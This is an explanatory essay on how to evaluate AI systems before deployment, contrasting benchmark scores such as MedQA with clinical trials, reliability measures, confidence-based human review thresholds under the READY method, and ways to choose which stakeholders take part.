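# Stakeholder participation in evaluating AI systems for deployment

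## What it means to evaluate an AI system for deployment

Evaluating an AI system for deployment means judging whether it is good enough for a particular use before people depend on it. That judgement matters to the engineers who build the system, the managers who answer for buying it, the staff or customers who use it, the people whose lives its output changes, and the regulators who may have to approve it. They do not all want the same information, so a test that is useful to one group can be useless to another.

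Deployment means either release, when the organisation that built a system (the developer) offers it to others, or adoption, when another organisation (the deployer) brings it into its own work. For example, a hospital group that buys a diagnostic assistant is adopting a system its developer has already released, and the two organisations may have tested it in quite different ways.

Two evaluations may test different things, one a model and the other a system. The model is the trained AI itself, such as a large language model, which has learned from vast amounts of text to write replies. The system is the model together with its tools, interface, safeguards and the people who work with it. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, illustrates the difference with the problem of AI making up facts. A general-purpose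 model may make a false historical claim, while a customer-service chatbot may describe a refund policy the company never had.

Most published results come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of test items and a scoring rule, which its makers offer as a measure of some task or ability. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) takes a similar definition from earlier work by Deborah Raji and colleagues. Benchmarks are the main tool of capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, usually under standard conditions. Deployment evaluation tests whether a system should go into use for a given purpose, in a given setting, under given safeguards. It has to cover matters that a benchmark usually leaves out, such as how much human checking the output needs.

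### A chatbot that passes the exam

Suppose a clinic is considering a chatbot for patients to consult before they decide whether to come in. The developer points to the model's score on MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. The score is likely to be high. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview, now an old model, reached 96%. The pass mark for humans is about 60%.

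An exam question supplies the relevant facts and lists the right answer among the options, whereas a patient at home has to work out which symptoms to mention. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this difference matters. In the study, 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios and were asked to name the likely conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants had the help of a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use, mostly internet search.

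When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in less than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. Some of the drop came from participants' first messages, which left out information the model needed in 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely. Across all conversations, the models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of cases, but participants often left it out of their final answer.

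The researchers also tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and the scores had little relation to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the benchmark while the people using it scored below 20%. All three models are well behind those of late 2026. Newer models may be better at drawing out a patient's story, but a higher exam score would not be evidence of that.

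*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a deployment evaluation of a related system. The trial took place in 16 Kenyan clinics with 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. About half had a language model built into their patient-record software, and the researchers followed 9,691 patients to see whose treatment failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the AI group, but it was too uncertain to rule out no benefit. Clinicians in the AI group wrote better notes and treatment plans.

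The trial also showed that clinicians often did not fully follow the software's advice, a problem that testing the model alone could not have found. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the software had raised its most serious alert and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them, but clinicians followed it fully in about 20%.

Language models may still be useful in clinics despite the results of the first two trials. *Accountability for large language models in health care* describes a third trial, with 2,069 patients, in which a chatbot designed with local stakeholders cut the average specialist consultation from 4.41 minutes to 3.14. In all three trials, the researchers could learn how well the system would work only by testing it with the people who would use it.

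### Four purposes of evaluation

The developer in this example was not being dishonest in quoting an exam score, but the score was relevant to someone else's question, not the clinic's. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a scheme for documenting evaluations, distinguishes four purposes that an evaluation can serve. The last column of the table below applies each to the chatbot.

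| Purpose | Whom it serves | What they need from the test | A question about the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Researchers and engineers building the system | Speed and detailed error analysis | Which kinds of case did the latest version get worse at? |
| Selection | Decision-makers choosing between models | Clear, comparable differences on tasks close to their own | Which of these four products handles cases like ours best? |
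| Deployment | Operators and regulators | Wide coverage of failures, above all rare and serious ones | What is the worst advice it gives, and how often? |
| Research | The wider research community | Sound measurement that others can reproduce | Does the exam measure medical reasoning at all? |

One evaluation can serve more than one purpose, but Bordes and colleagues point out that the design priorities for those purposes often conflict. For example, an engineer wants a test that runs in minutes and can be repeated all day, but once the team has tuned the model against the test items, a good score on them is poor evidence for anyone else. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim argues that this problem is fundamental and that better practice cannot fix it.

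Selection and deployment decisions also place different demands on a test. A fair comparison of four products needs the same items and scoring for all four, which favours a standard test over one built around a single clinic's patients and staff. But a standard test usually yields an average, which can hide the failure a regulator most wants to find because it gives a dangerous answer the same weight as any other wrong answer. In the UK study, two participants sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency care. The model told one of them to seek that care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

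Evaluating an AI system for deployment can require more secrecy than evaluating it for research. Scientists publish their test items so that others can check the work. An auditor may have to keep test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but Manheim notes that the public and policymakers can then see less of how the audit was done.

The scheme lists engineers, decision-makers, operators, regulators and scientists as the people an evaluation serves. It leaves out patients, as well as the nurses and receptionists who would have to deal with what the chatbot told patients.

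### Construct validity

Whatever an evaluation's purpose, its scores are useful only if they measure what its makers say they measure. This is difficult because nobody can observe "medical knowledge" or "fairness" directly. Psychologists have long faced the same problem with intelligence and depression. They call such a hidden property a construct, and a test has construct validity to the degree that its scores support claims about that construct.

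In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) explain construct validity using a depression questionnaire from the 1960s. A questionnaire that focused on sleep and appetite but neglected low mood would lack content validity because it would cover too little of the illness. Researchers can also check whether a questionnaire's scores predict later depressive episodes (predictive validity), agree with other measures of depression (convergent validity), and show little correlation with measures of unrelated things (discriminant validity).

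They then put MedQA through similar checks. They matched each exam question to ten real patient cases from a large medical centre in which the doctor's plan contained the same drug or diagnosis, and for each model they calculated

α = P(correct on the real case | correct on the exam question),

the chance that a model which got the exam question right would also get the matching patient right. If exam success carried over fully to patients, α would be close to 1. For GPT-4 it was 0.29, against an accuracy of 0.28 over all the real cases, so knowing that GPT-4 had passed the matching question added almost nothing. For Llama 3 the figures were 0.56 and 0.48. The experiment is a proof of concept with some rough edges: GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, and two cases that share a diagnosis may have little else in common. It does show that a benchmark's claim to predict practice can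 be checked against data that hospitals already hold.

Few benchmark makers check anything of the kind. The broadest evidence comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review with the same first author as the UK chatbot study. Twenty-nine experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, what task it used, how it scored the answers, and what its creators claimed based on the results.

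About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring. Nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) were contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about two in five benchmarks had a definition that was both written down and widely agreed on. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

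The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and when two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately. A contested definition is not always a fault, since people will disagree about what "harmlessness" means however carefully someone defines it. But anyone relying on a score for such a concept needs to know which definition it is based on, and roughly a fifth of the papers included no definition.

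A vague definition can have practical consequences. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and examined whether benchmarks with the same label rank models similarly. For safety labels, the agreement was often weak. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, resembled rankings from reasoning benchmarks more than those from other bias benchmarks, so a model may do well on BBQ largely because it reasons well. This should concern deployers who read developers' fairness claims, because Desai and colleagues report that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases.

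### What a benchmark score is still good for

Benchmarks are still useful to the clinic, mainly because they take little time and money and test every product the same way. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) credits automated tests with two strengths, scale and consistency across models. The Kenyan trial, by contrast, took nearly three months of enrolment in working clinics, and its investigators estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. No clinic can run trials like that for every product on the market, but it can read a table of benchmark scores in an afternoon and draw up a shortlist.

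The shortlist should include several models. In the MedQA experiment, GPT-4 scored higher than Llama 3 on the exam questions (71% to 54%) but lower on the real patient notes (28% to 48%). A clinic that shortlisted only the top exam scorer would have dropped the model that did better on the notes. It is safer to use the exam score to exclude models that plainly lack the necessary knowledge, then test several of the remaining models in conditions closer to the clinic's own.

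Benchmarks are also used to track progress, since anyone can run the same items on each new model. This works until scores cluster near the maximum. Gong and colleagues reviewed 39 medical benchmarks and found that leading models scored 84–90% on exam-style tests, which leaves little room to improve, and 45–69% on tests that imitate clinical practice. The two kinds of test are scored differently, so these ranges are only roughly comparable. But the practice-style tests still leave room for a buyer to see one model outperform another.

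### The call for an evaluation science

In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) accept that benchmarks gave AI researchers a shared direction, but argue that benchmarks are a poor basis for decisions about products in wide use. They draw three lessons from fields that have learned to test dangerous things.

Tests have to track real-world performance, including after launch. Reports of side effects from COVID-19 vaccination revealed a heart inflammation in young men and led to new dosage advice for them. Measures also have to improve with use. Car safety once meant correcting bad drivers, but it later came to include protecting occupants in a crash, and then protecting pedestrians and cyclists. Finally, evaluation needs institutions with the money and authority to run long, expensive tests. AI evaluation had a long way to go on tracking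 real-world performance alone, since by December 2023 fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with the system.

In August 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, sought comments on a draft framework that lets organisations assemble their own assessments from a menu of test events and tools. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the aim is to replace reliance on one-size-fits-all tests. Such a framework helps an organisation that already knows what it wants to find out, but it cannot determine what is worth finding out. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that any list of things to test favours some issues over others, because nobody can test for everything.

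For the clinic, someone has to decide whether the evaluation will cover missed emergencies, waiting times, patients who write poor English, or the extra calls to the front desk. Doing that well involves choosing who takes part, turning their questions into criteria that a system can pass or fail, and reaching a decision when the findings conflict.

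## How the criteria change when the question is whether to deploy

A capability test usually measures how often a model gives the right answer on a single attempt. That number leaves out much of what the clinic would want to know about its chatbot, such as whether two patients with the same symptoms would get the same advice, and how much time staff would spend checking the replies.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) offers twelve measures for questions like these, based on how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and car-making define reliability. The measures are for AI agents, which are systems that work through a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a booking database. The first four rows of the table below draw on these measures. The last three rows cover the money, time and staff the deployer needs to get a usable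 result.

| Criterion | What a deployer wants to know | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the system get the same case right every time? | Run each case several times and record how often every run succeeds |
| Robustness to rewording | Does it cope when people ask for the same thing in different words? | Divide its accuracy on paraphrased requests by its accuracy on the originals |
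| Calibrated confidence | When it reports 80% confidence, is it right 80% of the time? | Group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy |
| Severity of failures | How bad are its mistakes? | Grade each failure as low, medium or high severity and count each grade |
| Cost | What does a finished case cost, including staff time? | Add the price of running the system to the price of human review |
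| Delay | Does the result arrive in time to be useful? | Time each case from request to finished result, including any wait for a reviewer |
| Human review | How much of the output must a person check? | Find the smallest share of cases that people must review for the whole arrangement to be reliable enough |

### Repeated success

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it succeeds k times running is

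P(all k attempts succeed) = 0.9ᵏ,

which for eight attempts is 0.9⁸, or 43%. To have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, the agent would need to succeed on about 98.7% of single attempts.

Researchers call this measure pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is above 99.99% for the same agent and eight attempts. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate eight solutions, test them all and keep one that works. A clinic needs pass^k because each patient asking about chest pain gets only one answer, and every patient's answer needs to be right.

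In practice, attempts are rarely independent, and how failures cluster matters to a deployer. Two agents can both score 90% but differ in consistency. If one always fails on the same tenth of cases and always succeeds on the rest, it will get 90% of cases right eight times in a row. If the other has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any attempt, it will get only about 43% of cases right eight times in a row. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the first agent is easier to deploy safely because its owners can find the cases it fails on and add safeguards for them.

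To measure the difference, they run each task several times, calculate the success rate p for each task, and average (2p − 1)² over all the tasks. With enough runs, the agent with fixed weak spots scores 1 and the erratic one scores 0.64. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions and ran each question six times on 18 models. From those runs they estimated each model's chance of answering all four questions in a set correctly four times each, for 16 right answers in total. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on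 a single try, but they averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Small gaps between models also widened. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

If failures had been independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would have got all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The real models did much better because their errors were concentrated in particular questions. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every run, and the rest from questions it got wrong on some runs. A single test run will reveal a question that a model always gets wrong, but it will usually miss one that the model gets wrong one time in six.

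Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had tripped up at least one model in a test panel, so the 86% doesn't predict how these models would handle a clinic's ordinary messages. The study also doesn't show that people are more consistent than models, because the human testers, who got 90.8% of the original questions right, had only one try each.

### Rewording, confidence and severity

A model that passes one version of a question may fail another. Kelly and colleagues' study used sets of four versions. Among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the sets with any failure had failures on only one version, and the model answered the other three correctly on every run. A tester who tries a single version therefore learns less about the others than one might expect.

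Rabanser and colleagues tested rewording more directly. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks. They repeated each task five times and wrote five paraphrases of it. In separate runs, they made the agents' tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. Most agents coped well with the tool failures, but many lost accuracy when only the wording of the request changed. That weakness would matter a great deal to the clinic, because patients will not describe their symptoms the way a test author does.

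Stated confidence is useful to a deployer if it helps staff decide which answers to check. Even a perfectly calibrated chatbot can fail to do this. If it is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer, a nurse cannot use its confidence to find the 20% that are wrong. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure discrimination as well as calibration. They pair every success with every failure and calculate how often the agent was more confident in the success. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the general-assistant tasks, where some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones.

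For severity, they wrote rules that the airline agent had to follow, such as verifying a customer's identity and charging the right amount. A language model then looked for violations and graded each one 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The safety score is

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of the violations.

Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Severe violations were rare, though a score like this can hide them. An agent scores 0.99 whether it commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks or a high-severity one in 1%. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability average because good results elsewhere would mask rare disasters, and they publish the number of violations at each severity level.

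A deployer should ask how many errors received each severity grade and who set the grades. An airline might grade a double charge as medium severity, while a passenger who can no longer pay the rent because of it would grade it as more severe.

### Cost, delay and review in working systems

The remaining criteria depend on how an organisation uses the system. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) collected some of the best evidence on this for *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they surveyed 306 people who build agents and carried out 20 case studies, interviewing teams whose agents were in use or on trial. Their main survey results come from the 86 respondents whose systems were also in use or on trial. Every question was optional, so some percentages are based on only a few dozen answers.

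Interviewed teams said that the cost of running a model was negligible compared with the cost of the doctors or senior engineers who would otherwise do the work. Human review is expensive for the same reason. If one run costs 50 cents, an expert's review costs $20, and experts review 40% of cases, the average case costs $8.50. Halving the price of the model would save 25 cents per case, whereas cutting the review rate to 30% would save $2.

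Delay mattered less than the researchers expected. Sixty-six percent of the deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, often because they worked in the background on jobs that would take a person far longer. Only 5 of the 20 interviewed teams needed answers in real time. But delay was the main difficulty for the teams building voice agents, because callers will not sit through a long silence. A deployer has to set the acceptable delay according to the task. A clinic, for example, might allow a much longer delay for software that drafts letters overnight than for a chatbot that patients use.

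Most teams dealt with unreliable agents by limiting how much they did without human intervention. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% allowed fewer than five. Of those who answered the question about evaluation, 74% relied on experts, operators or users to check the output, and 52% used a language model as a judge, usually alongside human checks. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark set and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of the system. Feedback could be slow. One team that automated requests for insurance approval learned of mistakes only when they caused financial losses or delayed a patient's approval.

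These figures describe builders whose agents reached real users, and many of these builders were recruited through the researchers' own networks. The figures do not measure how the staff who had to do the reviewing viewed it, or how often cautious designs still failed. They do show that stakeholders' judgement was already the main test of an agent in practice, though few teams had turned it into a standard that another organisation could check.

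Some of the interviewed teams had a language model score its confidence in each response. They sent the low-scoring responses to experts, along with a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Teams that do this still have to choose the score below which every response gets reviewed. A higher threshold catches more bad answers but also gives experts more good answers to check.

### READY and the choice of an oversight policy

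*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to calculate where that bar should be. Scale AI's READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment) method finds the cheapest oversight policy that makes an agent reliable enough for a particular job. An oversight policy determines which outputs a person must review, correct or approve.

The four-step method was tested on clinical audits, in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent can answer yes, no, that the data are missing, or that the case is medically ambiguous, and it gives its confidence as a percentage.

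1. The evaluators define success for this workflow. In the main analysis, the agent's verdict had to match a reference verdict. A stricter version also required that the agent had made no disqualifying error in its procedure.
2. They run each agent on representative cases and record whether it succeeded and how confident it was. The study covered 16 agents and 750 cases.
3. They use half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold. The deployer would accept verdicts at or above the threshold and send the rest to a clinician. The evaluators look for the threshold that meets the reliability target with the least review, and in this study they aimed five points above the target because a threshold tends to look better on the cases used to choose it.
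4. They freeze the threshold and test it on the other half. The agent qualifies only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target. If it fails, they may not adjust the threshold and try again on the same cases.

The reliability of the agent and the reviewers together is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the share of verdicts accepted without review, a is how often those verdicts are right, and h is how often the reviewed cases end up right. The average cost of a case is

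C = m + r × (1 − c),

where m is the cost of running the agent and r the cost of one review. The evaluators choose the threshold with the lowest C for which R meets the target.

The table shows the results for four of the agents, all since overtaken by newer models, at a target of 76%.

| Agent | Accuracy on its own | Cases sent to review | Reliability with review | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
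| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Qualifies |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Qualifies |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | Does not qualify |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Qualifies only with full review |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 would look the same on a leaderboard. Over 10,000 audits, clinicians would review 3,920 cases with GPT-5.4 and 2,960 with Sonnet 5. If each review took 15 minutes, the 960 extra cases with GPT-5.4 would take 240 hours of clinicians' time.

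The difference comes from discrimination, since Sonnet 5 was better at giving its wrong verdicts low confidence. The formula and the study's figures imply that if clinicians had picked cases at random rather than by confidence, they would have needed to review nearly half of them with either agent to reach the 81% that the evaluators aimed for when choosing a threshold.

The other two agents in the table show why accuracy is a poor guide to how much review an agent needs. GLM-5.2 tied for the highest accuracy in the study, but its estimated reliability was not far enough above the target to pass the statistical test. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only workable threshold was one that sent everything to a clinician.

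Coarse confidence values also make comparisons at a single target noisy. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen had the better confidence signal, yet Qwen needed 61.9% review and MiniMax needed 33.9%. This happened because Qwen's nearest available threshold far overshot the target. A buyer should therefore compare agents across a range of targets before drawing strong conclusions from a gap like the one between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5.

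A larger uncertainty is that the study had no reviewers. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that clinicians would get 90% of the reviewed cases right, whichever cases the agent sent them. They acknowledge that a real policy would send reviewers cases that may be harder than average.

To make the assumption easier to check, they calculated how often reviewers would have to be right for each agent to qualify. The threshold was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4, so if clinicians were right only 75% of the time, Sonnet 5 would still qualify but GPT-5.4 would not. A hospital can replace the assumed figure with one measured in tests with its own staff. The Kenyan trial gives it a reason to do so, because clinicians there often disregarded the software's advice.

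### Who should set the target

Even with a target of 76%, about 1,440 of 10,000 audits using Sonnet 5 would end with the wrong verdict, and no clinician would have looked at about 1,140 of those cases.

Under the study's assumptions, a higher target requires much more review. At a target of 85%, every agent needs review on more than 90% of cases. Much of that increase comes from the assumed 90% accuracy of reviewers, which caps what any policy can achieve. A target of 85% plus the five-point margin reaches that cap.

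Chatrath and colleagues have each organisation declare its own target as an assumption, separate from the test results, so that another organisation can apply a different target to the same evidence. That leaves open who inside the organisation should declare it. The vendor is a poor choice because a lower target makes its product look cheaper to run, and the manager who pays for the reviewers has a similar interest.

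The cost formula covers the deployer's spending on running the agent and on review. It accounts for the harm a wrong audit does to a patient only through the target and an optional limit on severe failures. Clinicians and patients can judge that harm better than the finance department can, so they should help set both numbers. The staff who will do the reviews should confirm that they can handle the workload. The organisation's leaders remain accountable for the final figures and may have to weigh harm to patients against savings for the hospital.

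They should also set the target before anyone sees the results, so that they aren't tempted to choose whatever number the favoured system reached. The performance of the current arrangement is a sensible starting point, because a 76% target would be an improvement on human auditors who are right 70% of the time but a decline from auditors who are right 95% of the time. Pan and colleagues found that only 39% of the teams with deployed agents had compared them with the software or staff that did the job before, and 26% said no meaningful comparison existed.

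How much freedom the agent has also matters. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be useful to someone who checks its work but unacceptable if it acts alone.

### A benchmark built on a maintainer's standard

Some coding benchmarks now score a proposed change using the standards of one stakeholder, the maintainer, who looks after the software project and decides whether to merge the change. Older coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified count a change as correct if it passes a set of automated tests.

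The research organisation METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed those tests. The changes were written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR does not treat the result as a limit on the agents' ability, because they could not revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would. Still, a team that reads a 60% score as "solves 60% of our problems" would probably be disappointed.

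*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built around whether a project's maintainer would merge a given code change. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote the grading criteria. The current version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), has larger tasks from more projects and stricter requirements for correctness and design.

Some criteria are blocking, so a change that fails one scores zero however good the rest is. The clinic could use the same rule so that good advice about coughs never offsets a missed emergency. Cognition also reports the average cost of each run, so a buyer can see whether a cheaper model would do nearly as well.

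Six models that had scored close together on version 1.1, between 47.0% and 54.6%, spread out to between 23.9% and 45.5% on version 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed first, falling from 54.6% to 45.5%, while SWE-2 dropped from third place to last. Since the tasks changed along with the standards, nobody can tell from these scores how much of the fall is due to each.

A maintainer's approval also reflects only one group's standard. Maintainers care about the code's design because they have to live with it for years, while users may care more about how soon their problem is fixed. Cognition sells its own coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how the industry measures these agents.

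### Whether stronger models will close the gap

An optimist might argue that these problems are temporary, because models are improving quickly, benchmarks are getting harder to match, and a model that is always right is also consistent, robust and safe to leave unsupervised.

Recent results give this view some support. On Kelly and colleagues' strict measure, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%. Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability over 24 months of releases, but most of the models that Kelly and colleagues tested are newer.

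The gains are uneven, however. Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon beat its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, by 85.8% to 80.5%. Longer reasoning helped with some questions much more than others. It added 42.4 points to Gemini 4 Carbon's score on mathematical and rule-following questions but only 3.1 points on questions about images, and misread images accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers. A clinic whose patients send photographs of rashes would want to know that and could not learn it from an overall score. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach the same task.

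They accept that a perfectly accurate model would need no separate reliability test, but they argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Deployers are also likely to give better models longer jobs. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors and no chance to correct them, finishes a ten-step job 90% of the time and a hundred-step job 37% of the time. Real agents catch some of their own errors, so the decline should be less steep. Even so, moving from ten-step to hundred-step jobs could cancel out all the reliability a team gained from a better model.

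Harder benchmarks help when the added difficulty resembles the deployer's own problem. FrontierCode 2.0 is useful to a software team because maintainers wrote its criteria, and harder programming puzzles would help less. Humanity's First Exam exposed failures with questions that most people can answer in a minute or two. A harder exam would have left those questions out. No benchmark can determine how long a patient will wait for a reply or how many reviews a nurse can do in a shift.

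A new model can also disrupt a system that already works. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models because their prompts and tests depended on how those models behaved, and an upgrade would have broken them. Under READY, any material change to the agent requires rerunning the process and repeating the qualification. A stronger model may well need less review than the one it replaces, but the clinic would have to repeat the test on held-out cases to find out how much less.

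## Choosing who takes part and how much say they have

Someone has to set the clinic's reliability target, decide which failures would block the launch, and decide how much time nurses can spend checking replies. A finance manager and a patient would probably decide these differently, so the choice of participants affects the result before testing starts. It also matters whether participants can change the outcome or only give an opinion.

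### Drawing up the list

Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, give a three-part test for whom to include. An evaluation should draw on people who

- make or influence the decision to deploy the system,
- will use the findings, answer for them or feel their effects, and
- stand to gain or lose from how the evaluators set the criteria.

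The clinic's managers and senior doctor shape the decision about the chatbot. Nurses, receptionists and patients will be affected by the findings, and a regulator may ask to see them. Asking who gains or loses from the criteria identifies people the clinic might otherwise forget. If the clinic tests the chatbot only on messages in fluent English, patients who write poor English lose out, even if none of them hears about the evaluation.

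Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues (2024), in *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*, select stakeholders by four attributes instead:

- harm, or how badly the project could damage someone's interests;
- urgency, or how soon someone's claim needs an answer;
- legitimacy, or influence that even the people subject to it accept as justified;
- power, or the ability to impose one's will on others.

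Under a 1997 theory by Ronald Mitchell and colleagues, anyone with at least two of three attributes (urgency, legitimacy and power) is an important stakeholder. Jauhar and colleagues apply this theory to software that predicts whether prisoners awaiting trial will commit crimes. The prisoners qualify because they could suffer direct harm and their claims are urgent, so groups that can represent them should take part.

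The three-part test produces a long list with no order of priority. Ranking people by how many attributes they have helps a clinic that can conduct only twenty interviews, but it favours those who are already close to the decision. The chatbot's vendor qualifies because it has power and its contract gives it some legitimacy. A patient's daughter who has to deal with a bad reply could be harmed, but she has no other attribute until something goes wrong.

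It is safer to draw up the list with the three-part test and then use the attributes to decide whom to approach first. Nobody at risk of serious harm should be left off the list for lacking power. Jauhar and colleagues also rank power last when deciding who should join at which stage, and point out that powerful stakeholders will get involved anyway. They admit that the labels are subjective and that project managers usually have the authority to apply them.

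Even if a list of stakeholders passes either test, evaluators may consult only some of the people on it. Holmes and colleagues give an invented example in which a public rail operator considers a tool that ranks applicants for jobs as rail operations controllers. Their list of stakeholders includes the applicants, but the interviews are with HR staff, hiring managers and senior leaders, and the sample final brief names only HR screeners, a hiring manager and an operations representative. An operator that copied the example would list applicants as stakeholders without asking them about their concerns.

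A language model can help write a first draft of the stakeholder list. *ECHO* (2025) describes prompting a model to list active stakeholders, who build or influence a system, and passive ones, who are affected by it but don't contribute to it. For a hiring tool, the model's list included applicants' families, whom a busy HR department could easily miss. Holmes and colleagues also see a use for such drafts, but they warn that evaluators usually learn about unwritten matters, such as informal workarounds and time pressure, only by talking to people.

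The evaluation's report should include the finished list so that outsiders can see who is missing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting template, has entries for who built the evaluation, who ran it, whom they consulted and whom it affects.

### What each group knows and what may bias it

*Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (Jabbour, Chang and colleagues, 2025) discusses who should evaluate a tool that writes patients a summary of their appointment. Engineers can build automated tests, while clinicians and administrators know how the tool would fit into the hospital's work. Patients know how the summaries fit their own experience of health care, and lawyers know the privacy rules. They all also have something to gain or lose. The table applies the same reasoning to the seven groups in a typical deployment.

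| Group | What it knows that others do not | What may bias it | When it should enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | How the system works, what changed in the latest version, where it has failed before | A good result sells the product | Before testing, to disclose known weaknesses; after it, to fix faults |
| Business leaders | The budget, the alternatives, the organisation's legal duties | Expected savings, or a public promise to adopt AI | At the start, to state the purpose; at the end, to decide and answer for it |
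| Users | How the work is really done, including its shortcuts | Fear for their jobs, or hope of a lighter workload | When the purpose is set, during tests and after launch |
| Domain experts | What a correct answer looks like, and which errors are dangerous | Loyalty to their profession's habits and status | When the criteria are set and when testers grade the output |
| Affected people | What a mistake costs them, and circumstances the organisation never sees | Their own case may weigh more than other people's | Before anyone fixes the criteria, when results arrive and after launch |
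| Regulators | The law, and incidents at many organisations | The public blames them for harm more than for lost benefits | Early, to explain requirements; before a high-risk launch; after incidents |
| Independent evaluators | Test methods, and how similar products performed | They may need repeat business from the company they test | While the criteria are still open, then during testing |

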